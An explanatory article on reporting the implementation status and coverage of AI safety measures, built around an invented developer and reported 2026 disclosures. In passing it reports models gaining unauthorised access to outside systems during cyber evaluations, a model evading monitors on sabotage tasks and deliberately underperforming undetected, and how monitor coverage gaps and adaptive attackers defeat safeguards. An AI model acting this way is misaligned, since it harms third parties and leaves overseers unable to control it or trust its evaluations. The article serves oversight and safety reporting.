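# Reporting the implementation status of AI safety measures

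## What implementation status means and where developers report it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how they keep those models from causing serious harm, and much of this material describes safety measures. A safety measure, also called a safeguard or mitigation, is anything a developer does to reduce a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or cutting a test machine off from the internet. The implementation status of a measure is how fully it exists and operates on a stated date. Status is separate from how well the measure works, since one company may run a weak filter on every conversation while another has used an excellent filter only on a researcher's test set.

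An invented developer, Wexcombe AI, publishes a report on its newest model, W-2, on 1 October 2026 that says: "We protect W-2 with refusal training, a monitor for unauthorised actions, and network isolation." The sentence describes all three measures in the present tense, but their implementation status differs. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changed W-2 itself, so its effects are present wherever the model is used. The monitor is a second model that reads what W-2 does when it works as an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) and alerts a member of staff if something looks wrong. It runs only on the agents that Wexcombe's own programmers use. Network isolation, which would stop the machines that run W-2's agents from contacting anything outside an approved list, is still a design document with a target date of March 2027.

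| Where W-2 runs (invented example, 1 October 2026) | Refusal training | Monitor | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe's own coding agents | Operating | Operating | Planned |
| Customers' agents | Operating | Absent | Planned |
| Evaluation runs | Operating | Absent | Planned |

A board member who reads Wexcombe's sentence will count three layers of protection, but no row of the table has more than two, and two rows have only one.

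### Four questions inside one sentence

Wexcombe's sentence does not separate whether the measure exists, where it applies, whether it works, and who has checked. Real disclosures from 2026 show that the answers to these questions can differ widely.

A safety measure can be planned, partly built or fully in use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its follow-up post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers measures at almost every stage of completion. Anthropic had built and deployed a classifier, an automatic detector that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment before the action runs. It had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It was still building controls to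 stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it planned to deploy an updated classifier for some training environments. A careful reader can tell these stages apart by the post's verbs. Condensing the post into "Anthropic monitors and contains its agents" would lose those distinctions, as Wexcombe's sentence does.

Where a measure applies is easier to overlook, because a true statement about one model or one group of users reads like a statement about all of them. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes two levels of protection against chemical and biological weapons. The higher level includes real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users who are exempt from them. The lower level consists of less extensive measures, including harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher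 level, while Claude Sonnet 4, also in wide commercial use, had the lower one. The statement "Anthropic uses real-time classifiers against biological weapons" was therefore true of the company but would have misled a reader thinking of Sonnet 4. A measure can also leave out some groups of people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the filters were off in those conversations over eleven months.

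OpenAI also had a coverage problem. Agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by retrospective tests, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That claim makes sense only if those safeguards were not operating on the evaluation.

A measure can have complete coverage and still be ineffective. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the developer or user intends) to all use of the model with tools by outside customers. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks, and could deliberately underperform in tests without detection.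 OpenAI obtained these results largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how often Astra would try it unprompted. They do show that a report of monitoring on all tool use doesn't establish how reliably the monitoring detects misaligned behaviour.

Test results need the same care, since a good score may reflect only one of several measures. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the prompts in its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed the improvement to new training. OpenAI explained that it ran the jailbreak tests in the system card on the model directly, without the classifiers used in production, and that the tests therefore measure one layer of its defences. They provide evidence about refusal training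 but not about the other layers.

Most status claims rest on the developer's word, and outside reviews differ greatly in what the reviewer could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review relatively lightweight and disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Reviewers who see only a document can find weaknesses in its argument but cannot tell whether a monitor was switched on. For a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models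 of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A developer that described both reviews only as "external" would hide this difference in access.

### Rules, intentions and descriptions of the present

How strongly a present-tense sentence suggests that a measure is in place also depends on the kind of document it appears in. Some documents mainly set out what a developer will do if certain conditions arise, some announce what it hopes to build, and some describe what is running now.

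A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its most capable models. It mainly sets rules for the future, under which the developer will apply certain measures or stop if a model reaches a certain level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. All twelve include deployment measures, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

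OpenAI wrote its recent *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. Under it, the company assesses residual risk (the risk that remains after safety measures) in light of "implemented safeguards". If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it implements further measures that reduce the risk. Read strictly, "implemented" excludes measures that are still planned or in development. The framework also contains the sentence "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations", which uses the present tense to express a policy and gives no fact about a particular model at a particular time. A few pages later, OpenAI uses the present tense to describe current practice when it lists encryption and access controls for unreleased models. The type of document is therefore only a first guide to what a sentence means, and readers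 still need to interpret each sentence individually.

A roadmap describes what a developer intends to do. Anthropic says its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains its goals and specific plans for safety mitigations. A planned measure gives no protection until it is implemented.

A system card accompanies the release of a model and reports how the developer tested the model and what protects it. It mainly describes the state of affairs around the release date. The Astra card is a fairly good example. In it, OpenAI names the internal safeguards, including encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring that pages a human who can stop the work. OpenAI says these safeguards cover all tool-using inference with Astra models, and that it paused noncompliant workloads until they complied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary for the same launch, keeps the phrase "universal monitoring"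 but omits the paused workloads.

The meaning of a status statement can depend on its date. On 1 September, before it had released Astra to customers, OpenAI wrote that it was "deploying misalignment monitoring in production". Two days later, after the release, it used nearly the same words in the system card. Only the dates show that the first statement described monitoring that was about to start and the second described monitoring already in operation. By 29 September, OpenAI had logged six changes to the card, including a correction to health-related test scores after a misconfiguration.

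Risk reports cover more than a single release. Anthropic says that its February report assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally, and that it expects to publish such a report every three to six months. A risk report mainly describes the present, but part of it looks ahead. For each risk, Anthropic lists current mitigations under one heading and plans and hopes under another, "Looking forward". Classifiers appear under both, as a current mitigation against known chemical and biological weapons and as a "potential" later measure against novel ones. In the summary table of another of its risk documents, Anthropic lists internal monitoring as a current mitigation and better coverage of that monitoring as a hope, which is close to the position of Wexcombe's monitor. Outside organisations can also write risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report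 (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment period of 16 February to 16 March.

### The safety case

Most of the harm from Wexcombe's sentence comes when it is used as a premise in a safety case. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The top-level claim is that the system meets some safety objective. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Arguments support that claim, and evidence such as test results supports the arguments. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

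The fourth component, after objectives, arguments and evidence, is scope, which means the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a particular deployment with particular safety measures in place, so the argument can depend on whether those measures have been implemented. Their sketch of a scope includes an AI assistant that "will monitor activity" and flag suspected violations to a member of staff. The future tense is natural because developers typically write a safety case before they deploy the system. A safety case therefore describes the system as it is meant to be at deployment, and if the assistant is not running by then, the argument does not apply to the deployed system.

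Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics in older industries object that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review.

Developers seldom label their safety cases as such, but a document that argues for a safety conclusion about one model is effectively a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's deployed models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. They published the report with an internal review and one by METR. In February 2026 Anthropic published another "risk report", which argues that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, does not pose a significant risk of this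 kind. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers more models and makes the same sort of argument in eight numbered claims about misalignment. Claims 5 and 6 are that safety measures are likely, or somewhat likely, to mitigate catastrophic harm from various kinds of misalignment, and an appendix describes the monitoring and blocking measures. If part of the monitoring in such an appendix were only planned, the claims about mitigation would have less support, but a claim about the models' capabilities would be unaffected.

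An argument can also be inadequate even when every implementation status in it is correct. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that risk from automated research was very low.

### What a decision-maker loses

Suppose that Wexcombe's board approves the release of W-2 because of the three measures. In November a customer's agent gets stuck on a routine task and breaks into another company's server to get around the obstacle. Network isolation would have blocked this route, but it is not due until March. The monitor would have raised an alarm, but it does not run on customers' agents. Refusal training is in force, but it does little here because it was designed for harmful requests and the customer made none. The board believed that it was approving a release with three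 protections, but only refusal training was in place for this customer.

After the July disclosure, Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. That layer failed when a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic also blamed the models' alignment, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

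Alternatively, a developer can delay an activity until the planned measure is in place. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections, and that it restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Anthropic says it kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until the updated classifier was ready.

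Delaying a release has drawbacks, and a plan is still somewhat useful to a board. Wexcombe could release W-2 in April, after network isolation is due and someone has confirmed that it is running. It could also release W-2 now without the ability to act as an agent, and add that ability later. To make either choice, the board must know in October that network isolation does not yet exist.

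## Choosing a status and the evidence it needs

Wexcombe's board could have made its decision in October if the report had labelled each measure with its stage of implementation. Computer security, software engineering and spaceflight have used such labels for years. None of their scales fits AI safety measures exactly, and the reasons differ for each scale.

### Scales from other fields

US federal agencies write a system security plan for each of their computer systems. It lists the controls, which is the security field's word for safety measures. Crunchy Data's *PL-2*, a software vendor's copy of the governing rule, calls for a description of the controls "in place or planned", so a single plan can mix the present with the future. Each control therefore needs a status. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, defines five for OSCAL, its machine-readable format for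 these plans:

- Implemented: the organisation has put the whole control in place.
- Partial: it has put only some of the control in place.
- Planned: it intends to put the control in place, and the writer explains the plan in a remarks field.
- Alternative: something else does the job, again with an explanation in the remarks.
- Not applicable: the control does not apply to this system, with a justification in the remarks.

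The definition of "partial" is the least informative of the five and, oddly, does not mention remarks. Wexcombe's monitor would be "partial" whether it ran on 5 per cent of W-2's agents or 95 per cent. In OSCAL, a writer can avoid this problem by giving each component of a system its own status, according to NIST's *System Security Plan Model v1.0.0 XML Format Index*, an older edition. Wexcombe could then mark the monitor as implemented on its coding agents and, for the customers' agents, mark it as planned or leave the status blank. None of the five values describes a prototype, although NIST lets writers define their own.

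NIST's wording also does not specify whether an implemented control has to be running. Continuum GRC's *Understanding Implementation Status*, a compliance vendor's guide to the plans that cloud companies submit for US government approval, defines "implemented" as "fully implemented and operational", which requires the control to be running.

Some organisations use fewer values. USNH's *System Security Plan* (2024), a template from the University System of New Hampshire, has three boxes: implemented, planned to be implemented, and not applicable. None of these accurately describes a control that runs on only half of the servers.

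ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is coarser still. An organisation that wants certification writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, gives the reason for each, states whether each is implemented, and justifies leaving out any control on the standard's reference list. The required answer on implementation is yes or no, so a classifier that exists only as a design document gets the same "no" as a finished one due to go live tomorrow. Many organisations add columns of their own, and they usually keep the dates for unfinished work in a separate risk treatment plan.

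A related standard, ISO/IEC 33020, rates achievement by degree. Assessors use it to judge the capability of an organisation's processes, such as software testing. ISO/IEC (2015) set four ratings for each process attribute: not achieved (0 to 15 per cent), partially achieved (above 15 to 50), largely achieved (above 50 to 85) and fully achieved (above 85 to 100). The bands are still current. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), an assessment model for the car industry, contains the same four and notes that they are identical to those in the standard's 2019 edition.

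These percentages are unsuitable for reporting coverage because they express an assessor's judgement of how far a process has some attribute. "Fully" starts just above 85 per cent, so if Wexcombe applied the bands to its monitor, it could write "fully achieved" while running the monitor on 86 per cent of agents and leaving about one in seven unmonitored.

The standard also mixes implementation status with effectiveness. A process gets the lowest capability level if the organisation has not implemented it or if it "fails to achieve its process purpose". A missing monitor and an ineffective one would therefore get the same grade, though Wexcombe would have to build the first and redesign the second. A high grade also doesn't show that a process is running, since ISO/IEC (2019) cautions that a capability level means only that an organisation can perform its processes at that level, not that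 it will.

The scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA first described in the 1980s, includes prototypes. The National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* lists nine levels. At level 1, someone has observed and reported basic principles. Level 6 is a model or prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment. Level 7 is a prototype close to or the same as the planned operational system, demonstrated in the environment where it will operate, such as in a testbed aircraft. Level 8 is the finished system, qualified through tests, and level 9 is a system proven in successful missions.

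A readiness level doesn't show whether a particular company is running a technology today. In NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, it is essentially a history of what engineers demonstrated and under what conditions. Suppose that Wexcombe also has a new classifier, which it has tried only on stored transcripts, and an output filter, which worked well until the company switched it off in August.

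| Wexcombe's measure on 1 October 2026 | OSCAL's listed values | ISO/IEC 27001's required answer | Technology readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, running on coding agents only | Partial | Yes or no, and neither is right | 9 |
| New classifier, tried on stored transcripts | Planned, at best | No | 5 or 6 |
| Network isolation, designed but not built | Planned | No | 5 |
| Output filter, off since August | None fits | No | 9 |

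The readiness column is misleading in two places. The filter keeps its top score because it once worked. Network isolation scores 5 although Wexcombe has built none of it. It gets that score because companies have restricted network traffic for decades, and NASA starts proven technology at level 5 when the technology moves to a new architecture and environment.

AI developers have no shared scale for reporting implementation status. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety measures that its members are employing or researching. Its summary gives data filtering and targeted unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) as examples of the same type of measure. Only a later section classifies unlearning as exploratory and adds that a modest amount of retraining may reverse it. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake unlearning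 for standard practice.

### Assigning a label

Six labels are enough for most AI safety measures. "Implemented", "partially implemented", "prototype" and "planned" describe measures that are in use or may come into use. "Suspended" and "retired" describe measures that are no longer in use. A measure is suspended if the developer has switched it off but has decided to bring it back, and retired if the developer does not intend to bring it back.

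Before choosing a label, the writer should state what the measure does and what it applies to, as of a given date. For example, "The monitor alerts staff to unauthorised actions by W-2's agents, as of 1 October 2026" is specific enough to check, unlike "We have a monitor."

The stated function has to cover every part the measure needs. NASA gives a system the readiness level of its least ready element, or a lower one if engineers have never put the elements together. Wexcombe's monitor consists of a model that reads the agents' actions, a channel for alerts and a person on duty. If the alerts go to an inbox that nobody opens, the monitor does not alert staff, even though the model runs all day.

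The writer can then work through five questions:

1. Does the measure perform its stated function on the system today (that is, on the as-of date)? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Does it do so across the whole claimed scope? If yes, it is **implemented**. If no, it is **partially implemented**, and the writer names the part that it covers.
3. Did it perform that function on this system in the past? If yes, it is **suspended** if the developer has decided to bring it back and **retired** if not. If it never did, go to question 4.
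4. Has someone built it and tried it? If yes, it is a **prototype**.
5. Has the developer decided to put it in place and made someone responsible? If yes, it is **planned**. If no, it is an idea and does not belong in a list of safety measures.

Wexcombe's refusal training is implemented and its network isolation is planned. The monitor is partially implemented, because Wexcombe claims in the report that the monitor protects W-2, but it runs only on the company's own coding agents. Wexcombe could instead narrow the claim to "implemented on our own coding agents", which would be accurate but would no longer support an argument about customers.

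When a measure has both a current status and a planned one, the label should give the current status first, followed by the plan. Wexcombe's new classifier is a prototype, so if the company has set a release date, the label should read "prototype, deployment planned for January 2027".

Answering the questions still requires judgement. NASA acknowledges that even with clear definitions, assessors must judge how similar an object is to what is needed, and so whether it counts as a prototype. It recommends settling the terms first and leaving the decisions to an experienced team. Wexcombe could have two people label every measure separately, then discuss any they label differently.

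When the evidence does not support a label, the writer should choose a lower one that it does support. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, applies a similar rule to public documents, giving little or no credit for work that a developer may have done but does not report. Samadi also scores a document's quality separately from confidence in its evidence, and confidence is low when a claim rests mainly on redacted, unspecified or future-tense evidence. A neat status table can therefore score well for quality even if its evidence deserves little confidence.

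This rule can make a working measure with poor records look weaker than it is, which might lead a board to delay a release unnecessarily. The writer can reduce this risk by explaining the downgrade, for example: "Engineers report that the monitor also runs on evaluation machines, but we have no logs to confirm this."

### Hard cases

The status of a measure that is **built but switched off** depends on whether it was ever in use. If Wexcombe has finished its classifier but never turned it on, the classifier is a prototype. NASA would place the finished software at level 8, but the board needs to know that the classifier does not protect W-2. The output filter protected W-2 until August, so it is suspended or retired. A suspension should have a review date, since otherwise a developer can describe an abandoned measure as suspended for years. A measure that is off for only some users is partially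 implemented, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were during the eleven months when they were off for contractors' conversations.

**Running in observation-only mode.** Engineers often run a new filter on live traffic and only record what it would have blocked, to learn how many false alarms to expect. Suppose Wexcombe does this with its classifier and writes that the classifier "screens all customer traffic". The sentence is true, but most readers will assume that the classifier stops what it finds. As a blocking measure, it is still a prototype. If Wexcombe claims only that the classifier records suspicious traffic for staff to review, and staff do review it, that measure is implemented. "Records" and "blocks" are safer verbs than "screens" or "covers" because each describes one function.

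**Required by policy but not enforced.** Suppose a Wexcombe rule requires employees to run W-2's agents only on monitored machines, but no technical barrier stops them from using others. The safety measure is the behaviour that the rule is meant to produce. If Wexcombe checks the last 50 runs and finds that 46 were on monitored machines, the measure is partially implemented. If nobody has checked, Wexcombe can report only that the rule exists and that it does not know whether employees follow it.

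A measure can count as implemented without technical enforcement. For example, if two managers must sign a form before anyone copies a model, a complete set of signed forms that matches the record of copies is good evidence that the rule is followed. Technical enforcement mainly protects against mistakes and haste. In August 2026, Anthropic was still building it to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

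**Replaced by an alternative.** OSCAL treats "alternative" as a status, which hides the stage the alternative has reached. Suppose Wexcombe drops network isolation and decides to have staff approve each outside connection by hand. If no one has started approving connections, both the original and the alternative are absent, but the label "alternative" would obscure this. The replacement should have its own line and label. The original measure is retired if it ever operated. If it never did, the writer removes it from the list and notes the change. The writer should also compare what the two measures can stop, since someone approving two hundred connections a day may approve one that an automatic block would have refused.

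**Left to the customer.** NIST records a control's origin separately from its status. One origin is "customer-configured", for a control that the system provides but the customer has to configure. If Wexcombe offers its monitor to customers as an optional setting, it has implemented the option, but the monitoring is partially implemented at most because it operates only for customers who turn it on.

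**Carried over from an earlier model.** Wexcombe may run the monitor it built for its previous model, W-1, on W-2. The monitor keeps its status because it is operating, but its earlier test results are weaker evidence because W-2 may hide its actions in ways that W-1 never did. NASA is also cautious about reused technology. It first lowers the readiness level to 5, and engineers can raise it to 6 or 7 if they find that the new setting is close enough to the old one. Wexcombe should report the monitor's label as of October 2026 and state that the test results come from W-1.

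### Minimum evidence for each label

Readiness levels come with exit criteria. For level 9, in National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008), the criterion is documented results from actual missions. The six labels need something similar, and a reasonable minimum would be:

| Label | Minimum evidence | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | Settings for the whole claimed scope, recent records of operation, and a live test | A policy, a design document or a prototype's results |
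| Partially implemented | The same for the covered part, and a list of what lies outside it | The word "most" |
| Prototype | An identifiable version, and a record of what it was tried on and what happened | A demonstration without a written result |
| Planned | A recorded decision, a responsible person and a target date | "We are exploring" |
| Suspended | Records of earlier operation, the date and reason for switching off, and the condition for return | An intention to bring it back "soon" |
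| Retired | Records of earlier operation, the date and reason for withdrawal, and the name of any replacement | Its disappearance from the next report |

"Implemented" needs the most evidence because each kind covers a weakness in the others. Settings show what should be happening, but a settings page may still read "enabled" for a monitor that crashed last week. Records of operation would reveal the crash, but a log with no alerts could mean either that no agent did anything wrong or that the monitor missed a violation. An engineer can resolve this with a live test, by having an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action and checking whether the alert reaches the person on duty.

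The dates matter for suspended and retired measures because they let a reader check whether a measure was active during other events. If Wexcombe tested W-2's resistance to misuse in July, the output filter was still on, so the results may overstate how well the system that customers use in October resists misuse.

The types of attachment that NIST lists for OSCAL include policies, plans, screenshots, interview notes, raw data and the output of software tools. A writer could attach any of them to a control marked "implemented", but they vary in what they show. A policy shows only that someone wrote a rule, and a plan supports no label higher than "planned". Tool output and raw data come closest to showing that a measure ran, provided that they are dated and come from the right system.

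### Examine, interview and test

Someone then has to check the evidence. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls, sets out three methods, which the online notes *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* define. Examining means reviewing, inspecting, observing, studying or analysing documents, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means holding discussions with individuals or groups in the organisation. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

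For Wexcombe's monitor, an assessor could examine the settings and the alerts from September. The assessor could also interview the engineer on duty about what happened after the most recent alert. The engineer might say that the night shift mutes the alerts, which would not appear in any settings file. To test the monitor, the assessor could run the forbidden-action trial on several agents without warning the person on duty.

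The methods suit different labels. Network isolation is only planned, so there is nothing to test, and the assessor can just examine the design and ask the responsible engineer whether March is realistic. An assessor can test a prototype, but the result applies only where the test was run. To confirm that a measure is implemented, an assessor should use all three methods if possible. Interviews are the weakest evidence for that label, because an engineer can mistakenly believe that a monitor is running.

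Two assessors who both "tested the monitor" may have done very different amounts of work. SP 800-53A gives each method two attributes, depth (how rigorous the check is) and coverage (how much of the system it includes). NIST describes the lowest level of coverage, called basic, as a representative sample of the items under assessment. In a related guide for organisations outside the federal government, NIST lets the customer choose the depth and coverage. A report should therefore give the method and the sample along with the result, for instance "tested on 12 of 40 machines". It should also name who did the checking, since an engineer who tests their own monitor has an interest in the monitor passing.

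### Evidence from one day and evidence from six months

Testing a monitor in the morning does not show that it was on in the afternoon. Accountants deal with this problem in SOC 2 reports, which many online service companies give to their customers. An independent auditor gives an opinion in the report on the company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

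In a Type I report, the auditor considers the company's description of its system and judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results, including any control failures.

Suppose Wexcombe's monitor stopped working for nine days in July and nobody noticed. An auditor who prepared a Type I report dated 1 October would see a well-designed monitor and have no reason to look for a gap. For a Type II report covering April to September, the auditor would pick a sample of days and ask for the alerts and the staff's responses. The failure would appear in the report if one of those days fell in the gap, but not otherwise.

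A status claim needs the same distinction between a single date and a period. Evidence from one day can support "implemented as of 1 October", but "has protected W-2 since April" needs records from the whole period. A measure that went live last week has no such records, so a careful writer gives its start date to show readers how short its history is.

A SOC 2 report is rarely good general evidence of safety, though developers sometimes cite it that way. The company chooses which of its services the report covers. The criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and a company can satisfy them without monitoring its AI agents. A flawless Type II report on Wexcombe's customer database would provide no evidence about W-2's monitor. A SOC 2 report also doesn't cover anything that happens after its closing date.

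### What 60 successful tests show

A single live test can show that a monitor was on. A developer needs many more tests to claim that it is reliable, and people tend to overestimate what a perfect score proves.

Suppose Wexcombe's engineers have W-2 attempt 60 unauthorised actions and the monitor catches every one. If the monitor's true failure rate (the share of such actions it misses) is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of actions would get a perfect score 55 per cent of the time, and one that misses 2 per cent would get it 30 per cent of the time. A perfect score is therefore quite likely even when the monitor has a real weakness.

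To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, Wexcombe looks for the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9 per cent

Wexcombe can rule out failure rates above 4.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. If W-2's agents attempted 1,000 unauthorised actions of this kind in a year, the monitor could miss 49 of them and still be consistent with the tests. The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above 4.9 per cent, fewer than one in 20 such sets of tests would show no failures. It isn't the probability that this monitor is good enough.

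When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the limit, which here is 5 per cent. Wexcombe would need 299 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and 2,995 to reach 0.1 per cent. A single failure in the original 60 tests would raise the limit to about 7.7 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the 60 actions are independent and resemble the actions that the monitor will face in use. If the engineers wrote six actions and reworded each one ten times, the tests provide much less evidence than 60 independent actions would. If they ran every test on the company's coding agents, the result provides no evidence about customers' agents, where the monitor doesn't run. If they tested a prototype, the 4.9 per cent figure applies only to the prototype.

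These assumptions don't hold for an adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and tries something different rather than picking attempts at random from Wexcombe's list. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models trained to refuse direct harmful requests may still comply when someone rephrases the request, splits it into steps or places it in another context. Monitors and classifiers can have similar blind spots, which an adaptive attacker will look for.

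If a measure fails 4.9 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Learning helps the attacker far more than repetition, because a wording that works can be used again, and the measure's failure rate against that wording may be close to 100 per cent. The 4.9 per cent is therefore a valid upper limit for the kind of action that Wexcombe tested, but not for an attacker's success.

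The 60 tests are still worth running. They make it very unlikely that the monitor misses one in ten ordinary unauthorised actions, since a monitor that did would get a perfect score less than once in 500 tries. For evidence about attackers, Wexcombe has to let skilled people attack the monitor, show them the results of each attempt and give them time to adapt. The Forum lists outside red teams (people a developer asks to attack its system) and bug bounties, which pay strangers for finding weaknesses. Their results should be reported with the amount of effort the testers made. "Four testers with full feedback found no way past the monitor in 40 hours each" gives a reader some idea of how determined an attacker would have to be, though a fifth tester might have found a way in less time.

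## Stating coverage, configuration and date

The label "partially implemented", like OSCAL's "partial", is uninformative by itself. A reader also needs to know how much the measure covers, out of what total, which configuration it runs in, and the date on which this was true.

### Choosing the denominator

On a typical day, staff at Wexcombe start 10,000 workloads with W-2. A workload is one job for the model, such as fixing a bug or taking a test. The monitor covers the 9,500 workloads that are coding jobs but not the 500 that are evaluation runs. Wexcombe classes 400 of the 10,000 as high-risk, either because the agent can reach important systems or because engineers have lowered its safeguards for a test. Of these 400, 240 are coding jobs and 160 are evaluation runs.

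| Daily workloads inside Wexcombe (invented example, 1 October 2026) | Total | Monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Other | 9,600 | 9,260 | 96.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The right coverage figure depends on the safety claim it supports. Suppose Wexcombe's safety argument claims that staff would get an alert if an agent broke into another company's systems. An agent could do that mainly from a high-risk workload, so the claim needs the 60 per cent figure for those workloads. The monitor does cover 95 per cent of all workloads, but that figure mostly reflects thousands of routine jobs that were unlikely to cause this harm. It would be the better figure if the claim were, for example, that staff would notice an agent deleting a colleague's files, which almost any coding agent could do.

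Using the wrong figure distorts any estimate that depends on it. Wexcombe's 60 tests put the upper limit on the monitor's failure rate at 4.9 per cent. At that limit, the monitor catches 95.1 per cent of the serious actions it sees, and the share of all serious actions that it catches is the coverage multiplied by 95.1 per cent:

With overall coverage: 0.95 × 0.951 ≈ 0.90

With high-risk coverage: 0.60 × 0.951 ≈ 0.57

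The board would expect the monitor to miss about 10 in 100 serious actions, but the better estimate is 43. That estimate assumes that serious actions are equally likely in every high-risk workload. If they are three times as likely in an evaluation run as in a coding job, the monitor covers a third of the risk, since 240 ÷ (240 + 3 × 160) = 1/3.

The choice of figure also affects what Wexcombe does next. If it extends the monitor to the 340 ordinary evaluation runs, overall coverage rises to 98.4 per cent and high-risk coverage stays at 60 per cent. If it extends the monitor to the 160 high-risk runs, overall coverage rises only to 96.6 per cent, but high-risk coverage reaches 100 per cent. A manager who watches only the overall figure would choose the first option. Wexcombe should write down its definition of "high-risk" before it counts the runs, because otherwise it could reach 100 per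 cent by reclassifying the 160 unmonitored runs as ordinary.

The total can be incomplete. Wexcombe's 10,000 workloads don't include those run by its customers' agents. If customers run 40,000 workloads a day, the monitor covers 9,500 out of 50,000, or 19 per cent.

The unit used to count coverage also matters, because workloads differ in size. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI described a research project in which 10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem. A developer that counted such a project as one workload could leave it unmonitored with almost no effect on its coverage figure.

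### The configuration in which a measure runs

A model's configuration consists of its version, the tools and network access it has, which safeguards are on, and whether each safeguard blocks actions or only records them. Developers often change the configuration for tests, so a measure that protects customers may be absent during those tests.

This was the case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the models as "operating with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the production safeguards, which protect ordinary use by customers, were down as part of the testing procedure. This was sensible, because testers learn little about whether a model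 could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. But it meant that the production safeguards gave no protection in that evaluation, however well they worked for customers.

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluation either, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. The needs of the test make this gap harder to explain, because a monitor can watch a model without stopping it from showing what it can do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, and had not applied it to all runs with tools. An accurate status table for July would therefore have needed separate rows for customers' use and cyber evaluations, with different entries for the same safeguards.

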